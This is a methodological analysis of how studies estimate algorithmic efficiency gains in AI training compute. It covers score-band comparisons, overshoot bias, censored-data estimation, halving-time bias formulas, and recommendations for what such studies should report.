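An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* limits overshoot by comparing only models with similar scores. The researchers divided their capability scale into bands 0.3 units wide, such as 1.4 to 1.7. In each band they took the first model with a compute estimate, kept each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones, and fitted a line if at least three models remained. Bands are needed because, as Epoch AI notes, hardly any models have exactly the same score.

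The ten bands, from lowest to highest, gave yearly falls by factors of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2, with a median of 10. The researchers call the method "quite unreliable" and give it less weight than their estimate from model families, mainly because each band held only 6 to 12 models before they picked out the record holders. The bands also overlap: those that gave 400 and 300 run from 1.2 to 1.5 and from 1.3 to 1.6, so they are closer to one observation than two.

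Scher found the complaint about data odd, because the family-based estimate takes its slope from only 12 models. Shah answered that the number of models was less of a problem than the results, which were spread too widely and changed too much with choices that shouldn't matter. Moving the edges of the bands by 0.1 or 0.2 units can change the answer from 400 to 10, which supports his point.

A wider band leaves more overshoot. With the average slope from the LLaMA families, k = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units means a factor of exp(0.3 / 0.168), or about 6, in compute. With the lowest of the three slopes, 0.12, the factor is about 12. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both fall in the band from 1.4 to 1.7 and so count as equal, although reaching GPT-4's score takes an estimated 3.3 times as much compute as reaching Claude 2.0's.

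Suppose two developers use identical recipes a year apart, and the earlier model finishes at the top of the band while the later one finishes at the bottom. The method would show a sixfold fall in required compute over the year, with no progress in the recipe. If the models were six months apart, the rate would be 36-fold a year. This order is more likely than the reverse, because a model that finishes low in the band needs less compute and so is more likely to become a record holder.

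The band also excludes any later model that scores above it with less compute than every model inside it, even though such a model is clear evidence that the field has become more efficient at that level. Counting every model at or above the target would include it. Narrower bands reduce the remaining overshoot but worsen the shortage of data. A band of 0.1 units would cut the possible error from a factor of 6 to 1.8, but it would hold about a third as many models, and most bands would then have too few record holders to fit a line.

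Short gaps between releases also cause problems here. GPT-5 showed a fivefold saving over Grok 4, which was one month older. If that saving were repeated every month, it would reach 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. The researchers give this as an example of what the method could wrongly report.

### Holding compute fixed instead

In the same appendix, the researchers also reversed the comparison. They measured how much the best capability score rose each year among models trained with about the same total compute, within a factor of √2 either way. This avoids overshoot because a model's final score is the result of its whole run, so there is no need to estimate when it passed some other score.

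The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year across 19 compute levels, with a median of 0.4. With the slope k = 0.168, the median converts to an 11-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, close to the median of 10-fold from the bands. The extremes convert to 1.8-fold and about 14,000-fold, so removing overshoot did little to narrow the spread. Most of the spread must come from having few models and from real differences between developers.

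The medians agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both use the same capability scores and compute estimates, so an error in those would affect both.

### Treating each model as a limit

A more careful method would treat each final score as giving a limit on the compute needed to reach the target, instead of a measurement of it. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above or below some limit, and interval-censored when they know only that it lies between two limits. For example, if a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the trial.

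As described in the first section, the upper limit is the total compute of a model that finished above the target, and the lower limit is the total compute of a model from the same recipe that finished below it.

To get an estimate from such intervals, a researcher needs an assumption about how much recipes differ. Let m be the logarithm (base 10) of the compute that a typical recipe of that date needs for the target, and let s be the spread among recipes on the same scale. If one model missed the target with C_low and another passed it with C_high, the probability of seeing that pair is

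P = Φ((log C_high − m) / s) − Φ((log C_low − m) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best estimate is the m that makes the observed pair most probable.

In the invented example, the newer method's small model scored 64 after 4 × 10²² FLOP, below the target of 70, and its large model scored 80 after 10²⁴ FLOP. The baseline had reached 70 two years earlier with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. We assume s = 0.3, which means that recipes typically differ by a factor of 2. The fourth column adds another developer's model from the same month, which scored 72 after 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

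| Typical compute needed for 70 (FLOP) | Halving time | Probability of the pair | Probability with the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²² | 4.5 months | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 8 months | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 5 × 10²³ | 14 months | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁴ | 35 months | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With only the pair of models, halving times from 6 to 14 months are almost equally probable. Using the large model's total compute would have given 35 months, at the edge of the plausible range. A score band from 68 to 72 would have contained neither model. Adding the third model rules out the longer halving times, and the most probable compute becomes about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to a halving time of about 6 months.

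For a series that spans several years, the researcher replaces m with a falling line, a − b·t, and finds the a and b that maximize the product of the probabilities for all the models. A model far above the target then has almost no influence on the fit. GPT-4 would imply only that reaching a score of 5 in March 2023 took at most GPT-4's total compute. Nearly any trend satisfies that limit, so GPT-4 could no longer raise the start of the line.

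Models that missed the target would also contribute to the estimate. In Scher's main data, 80 models scored at least 5 but only 15 of them reached 45, so counting only models at or above the target leaves the other 65 out of the series for 45.

But those misses bring back the problem that Shah raised. Llama 3.1 405B scored below 30 in July 2024 after about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with about a tenth of the compute. If Llama's miss were treated as a strict limit, a score of 30 would have needed more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and the whole difference would count as progress. The spread s has to be wide enough to allow for inefficient recipes, which makes every limit less informative.

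The approach also ignores how far a score is from the target. If the target is 70, a score of 72 counts the same as a score of 80, although the model that scored 72 probably needed only a little less than its total compute to reach 70. The correction in the previous section uses this distance, but it needs a slope from a similar family. The two approaches also answer slightly different questions from Scher's, because they estimate the compute that a typical or particular recipe needs, while his records show the least that anyone in the field has used.

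We know of no published estimate of algorithmic progress that treats final scores as censored data, although the statistical methods are standard and Scher's data are public. Scher's records use the upper limits as if each were the exact compute needed.

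## How far do these choices move a measured halving time?

A halving time is calculated from two compute figures and the time between two models. Stopping the count at the target, changing the schedule, and picking another network size each multiply one of the compute figures by some factor, so the same formula gives the effect of any of these choices.

### The bias formula

Let C_old and C_new be the compute that the two methods needed for the target, and suppose a study uses the larger figures O_old · C_old and O_new · C_new instead. If the study counts whole runs, O_new is the newer model's overshoot factor. A baseline whose own final score is the target can't overshoot it, so O_old is its total compute divided by the compute that would have been enough for that score. The measured efficiency factor is

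R_measured = (O_old · C_old) / (O_new · C_new) = R · O_old / O_new.

Taking base-2 logarithms and dividing by the time between the models gives the number of halvings per month:

1/T_measured = 1/T + log₂(O_old / O_new) / Δt.

The error adds or removes a fixed number of halvings, however large the true gain is. The table shows the effect for a true eightfold gain in 24 months, which is three halvings of 8 months each.

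| O_old | O_new | Measured efficiency factor | Halvings | Measured halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 months |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 months |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 24 months |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 5 | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | None |

Equal errors cancel. An error only in the newer model hides progress, and one only in the older model invents it.

The third and fourth rows each contain an error of two halvings, but one lengthens the halving time by 16 months and the other shortens it by about 3. Averaging halving times therefore makes progress look too slow. The mean of 24 and 4.8 months is 14.4 months, while averaging the halvings per month gives the correct 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure, 8.95 months, is a mean of halving times from resampled data. Their central coefficients give about 8.1 months, and the difference probably comes from the slow tail of the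 resampled estimates, which extends to 25 months.

### Why long series are safer

A fixed number of extra or missing halvings changes the measured halving time less when the series contains more halvings. In the table, the true halving time is always 8 months and the error is always a factor of 4.

| Time between the models | True halvings | Error in the newer model | Error in the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
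| 12 months | 1.5 | None: compute seems to rise | 3.4 months |
| 24 months | 3 | 24 months | 4.8 months |
| 48 months | 6 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 84 months | 10.5 | 9.9 months | 6.7 months |

A series must span at least ten true halvings for a fourfold error to change the measured rate by no more than 20%. Ten halvings take nearly seven years if the halving time is 8 months, and two and a half years if it is 3 months. The longest series in MIRI's data covers 29 months.

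Fitting a line through more models somewhat reduces the effect of an error in the first or last one. If n models are evenly spaced in time, a fraction 6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)) of that error carries over to the slope. The whole error carries over with three models, 64% with seven, and about half with ten. In the 24-month example, seven models would give 14 months instead of 24. An error in the middle model of an odd-numbered series doesn't change the slope.

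Length gives no protection if overshoot keeps growing. Suppose the newest model's overshoot factor doubles every D months because developers train ever further past an old target. Then

1/T_measured = 1/T − 1/D,

and the length of the series drops out. With a true halving time of 8 months and D = 12, the measured figure is 24 months whether the series lasts two years or ten. The AlexNet comparison comes close to this case, since an overshoot factor of 88 after 84 months amounts to a doubling about every 13 months.

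### How the height of the target matters

Nearly every model passes a low target, many by a wide margin, so uncorrected overshoot is large. But the series can start early, and its length reduces the error's effect on the measured halving time. Few models reach a high target, and most of those finish close to it. The records then fall within a few months of each other, so any remaining error has a large effect.

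The table below uses MIRI's data. Its fifth column shows how a fourfold error in the first or last record would affect a line drawn between the two. The last column gives the slowest and fastest yearly fall in compute that Scher found after removing one record holder at a time and recalculating the records.

| Target score | Models that reached it | Records | Time covered | Effect of a fourfold error on the yearly factor | Yearly fall with one record holder removed |
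|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 29 months | 1.8× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 13 months | 3.5× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 28 months | 1.8× | 8× to 13× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 12 months | 4× | 50× to 320× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 7 months | 12× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 36 days | 1.3 million× | Too few records |

The target of 10 is low, but it has only three records, and removing one can change the measured halving time to almost any value. The number of records and the time they cover therefore matter more than the target's height alone.

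Erdil and Besiroglu object to fixed targets for a different reason. Early methods can soon reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but with a hard target they seem to explain nearly everything. The halving time they estimate falls from 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%.

Their fitted equation explains most of this pattern. It makes accuracy P the product of two S-shaped terms,

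P = σ(C) · σ(D),

where C rises with compute and D with the number of training images, and both also rise with the year. However much compute a developer adds, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), so this term acts as a ceiling set by the data. Call the ceiling s. With their central coefficients, the natural logarithm of the compute needed for a target P falls each year by

[0.159 + 0.019 · (1 − s) / (1 − P/s)] / 0.154.

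The 0.159 is the yearly gain in using compute, and the 0.019 is the yearly gain in using data. As P approaches s, the fraction after 0.019 grows without limit, and a tiny rise in the ceiling saves an enormous amount of compute. In 2017, the ceiling for a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs was about 86.7%. Using that value gives almost exactly their figures for the four lower targets:

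| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Published halving time | Recalculated for 2017 | Target as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months | 69% |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.4 months | 81% |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.7 months | 92% |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.4 months | 97% |
| 88% | 0.67 months | Out of reach | 101% |

The fitted ceiling for ImageNet passes 88% only in 2023, so the figure of 0.67 must be based on more training data or a later date. The paper's appendix doesn't explain this.

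The speed-up at higher targets depends entirely on the estimate of 0.019, whose confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If the true value were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every target. The tenfold spread is therefore weak evidence that progress is faster at higher accuracy. Other evidence is mixed. Progress at higher targets was slower on Atari but faster on simulated robots, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

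### Fitting a scaling law instead

Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing a target by estimating the yearly gain directly from the fitted equation. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes this as effectively averaging over targets.

They also argue that some methods help only at a certain scale. Karpathy found that a miniature vision Transformer did badly when he limited it to the compute of a small image network from 1989. A test at a low target could therefore make a modern design look worse than an old one, so they prefer to judge each model at the scale its developers chose.

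The fit also depends on the researchers' choices. Their data were too sparse to pin down the effect of training images. The estimated effect was unrealistic in about 5% of resampled datasets until they added assumptions about its plausible size. Quite different sets of coefficients also fitted the data about equally well. The researchers left out networks found by automated design searches, which would exclude EfficientNet-b0, the record holder in the AlexNet study.

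The language-model estimate by Ho and colleagues has similar problems. It assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which Anson Ho calls clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The newsletter also gives a wider interval, based on updated data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year. This corresponds to halving times of about 2 to 20 months, compared with 4.5 to 14.3 months in the paper.

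### The case for a fixed target

A fixed target measures how long it took, after someone first reached a capability with a certain amount of compute, for others to reach it with less. MIRI's post calls this catch-up progress. Calculating it requires release dates, scores and compute figures, but no assumption about the shape of a scaling law. It is also the relevant measure for a rule that monitors training runs above a compute threshold, because such a rule concerns particular capabilities, not an average over all of them.

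If the pace really differs between targets, a single average hides the difference. Giving results for several targets would show it, as Hernandez and Brown tried to do with ResNet-50's score.

The gap between the two approaches' headline numbers also overstates their disagreement. Epoch AI points out in its summary of the image-classification work that the interval of 4 to 25 months includes the AlexNet study's 16 months.

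The objection is strongest for targets that the old method never came near. Hernandez and Brown accept this, and recommend showing the whole graph of performance against compute when the comparison would give an astronomical number with little meaning. A fixed target works best when both methods have reached it in actual runs. Otherwise, the researcher needs a fitted curve, and the answer depends on the curve's shape.

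### The choices side by side

The table collects the cases from earlier sections and converts yearly factors into halving times. "None" means the newer method appeared to need at least as much compute as the older one.

| Study and comparison | Choice | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, ShuffleNet v2 | Compute to target / all 90 epochs | 16 / 30 |
| Hernandez and Brown, EfficientNet-b0 | Compute to target / whole published run | 15 / none |
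| Hernandez and Brown, EfficientNet-b0 | AlexNet trained for 90 / 62 epochs | 15 / 17 |
| Hernandez and Brown, ResNet-50 | Smooth / stepped learning-rate schedule | 36 / none |
| Hernandez and Brown, ResNet-50 | Full-sized / shrunken network | 36 / 19 |
| Hernandez and Brown, Transformer and Seq2Seq | Compute to match / whole run | 6 / 10 |
| Hernandez and Brown, AlphaZero | Compute to match / whole run | 4 / 5.6 |
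| Dorner, Atari, in samples | Target set by DQN / C51 | 11 / 18 |
| Dorner, Atari at C51's score, in samples | Fit to all publications / record dates only / continuous record | 18 / 1.2 / 43 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Target of 60% / 84% / 88% | 7.7 / 5.4 / 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Preferred equation / ten best equations | 8.4 / 7.8 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gap between exponents as measured / 25% wider / 25% narrower | 11 / 9 / 15 |
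| Forethought | Compute grows as for leading models / stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7 / 13 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from model families / all models / compute and date together | 4.7 / 8.4 / 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, score bands | Median / slowest / fastest band | 3.6 / 12 / 1.4 |
| MIRI | Weighted mean / median over targets | 2 / 2.9 |
| MIRI, target of 10 | Main data / most reliable compute estimates only | 2 / 58 |
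| Karpathy's nanochat and GPT-2 | Dollars / estimated FLOP | 9 / 19 |

Among the rows that give a figure for every choice, the spreads are widest in series where the record changed only a few times, such as C51's on Atari and the target of 10 in MIRI's data. A few rows compare different quantities that are each worth knowing, such as dollars and FLOP, rather than better and worse measurements of one quantity.

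### What a study should report

Dorner asks researchers to state how many samples their program needed to reach well-known scores, especially those that earlier papers used as targets. For compute, Hernandez and Brown note that every experiment already produces the necessary learning curve, so publishing it costs little. A reader who wants to redo the choices in a comparison needs the following for both the older and the newer model:

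- The training curve as numbers, with the score and the FLOP used so far at every evaluation from the start of the run. The reader can then apply any target the run reached and calculate the overshoot factor.
- The learning-rate schedule, including the warm-up, the planned length and the point where the rate starts to fall, and whether the scores come from averaged weights. These details show whether the model crossed the target while its learning rate was still high.
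- The crossing rule and the interval between evaluations. Giving the crossing under a second rule as well shows how much noise affects the result.
- The crossing compute for every random seed, including a count of the runs that never reached the target.
- The tuning on each side: the number of trials, the ranges searched, and whether the goal was to reach the target quickly or to get the best final score. If the researchers tuned only one method, they should also give the result with neither tuned.
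- The dates and the way of counting FLOP. Dating one model by its paper and the other by its release changes the halving time directly. Counting FLOP in different ways for the two models can change the efficiency factor by up to a factor of 2, or one whole halving.
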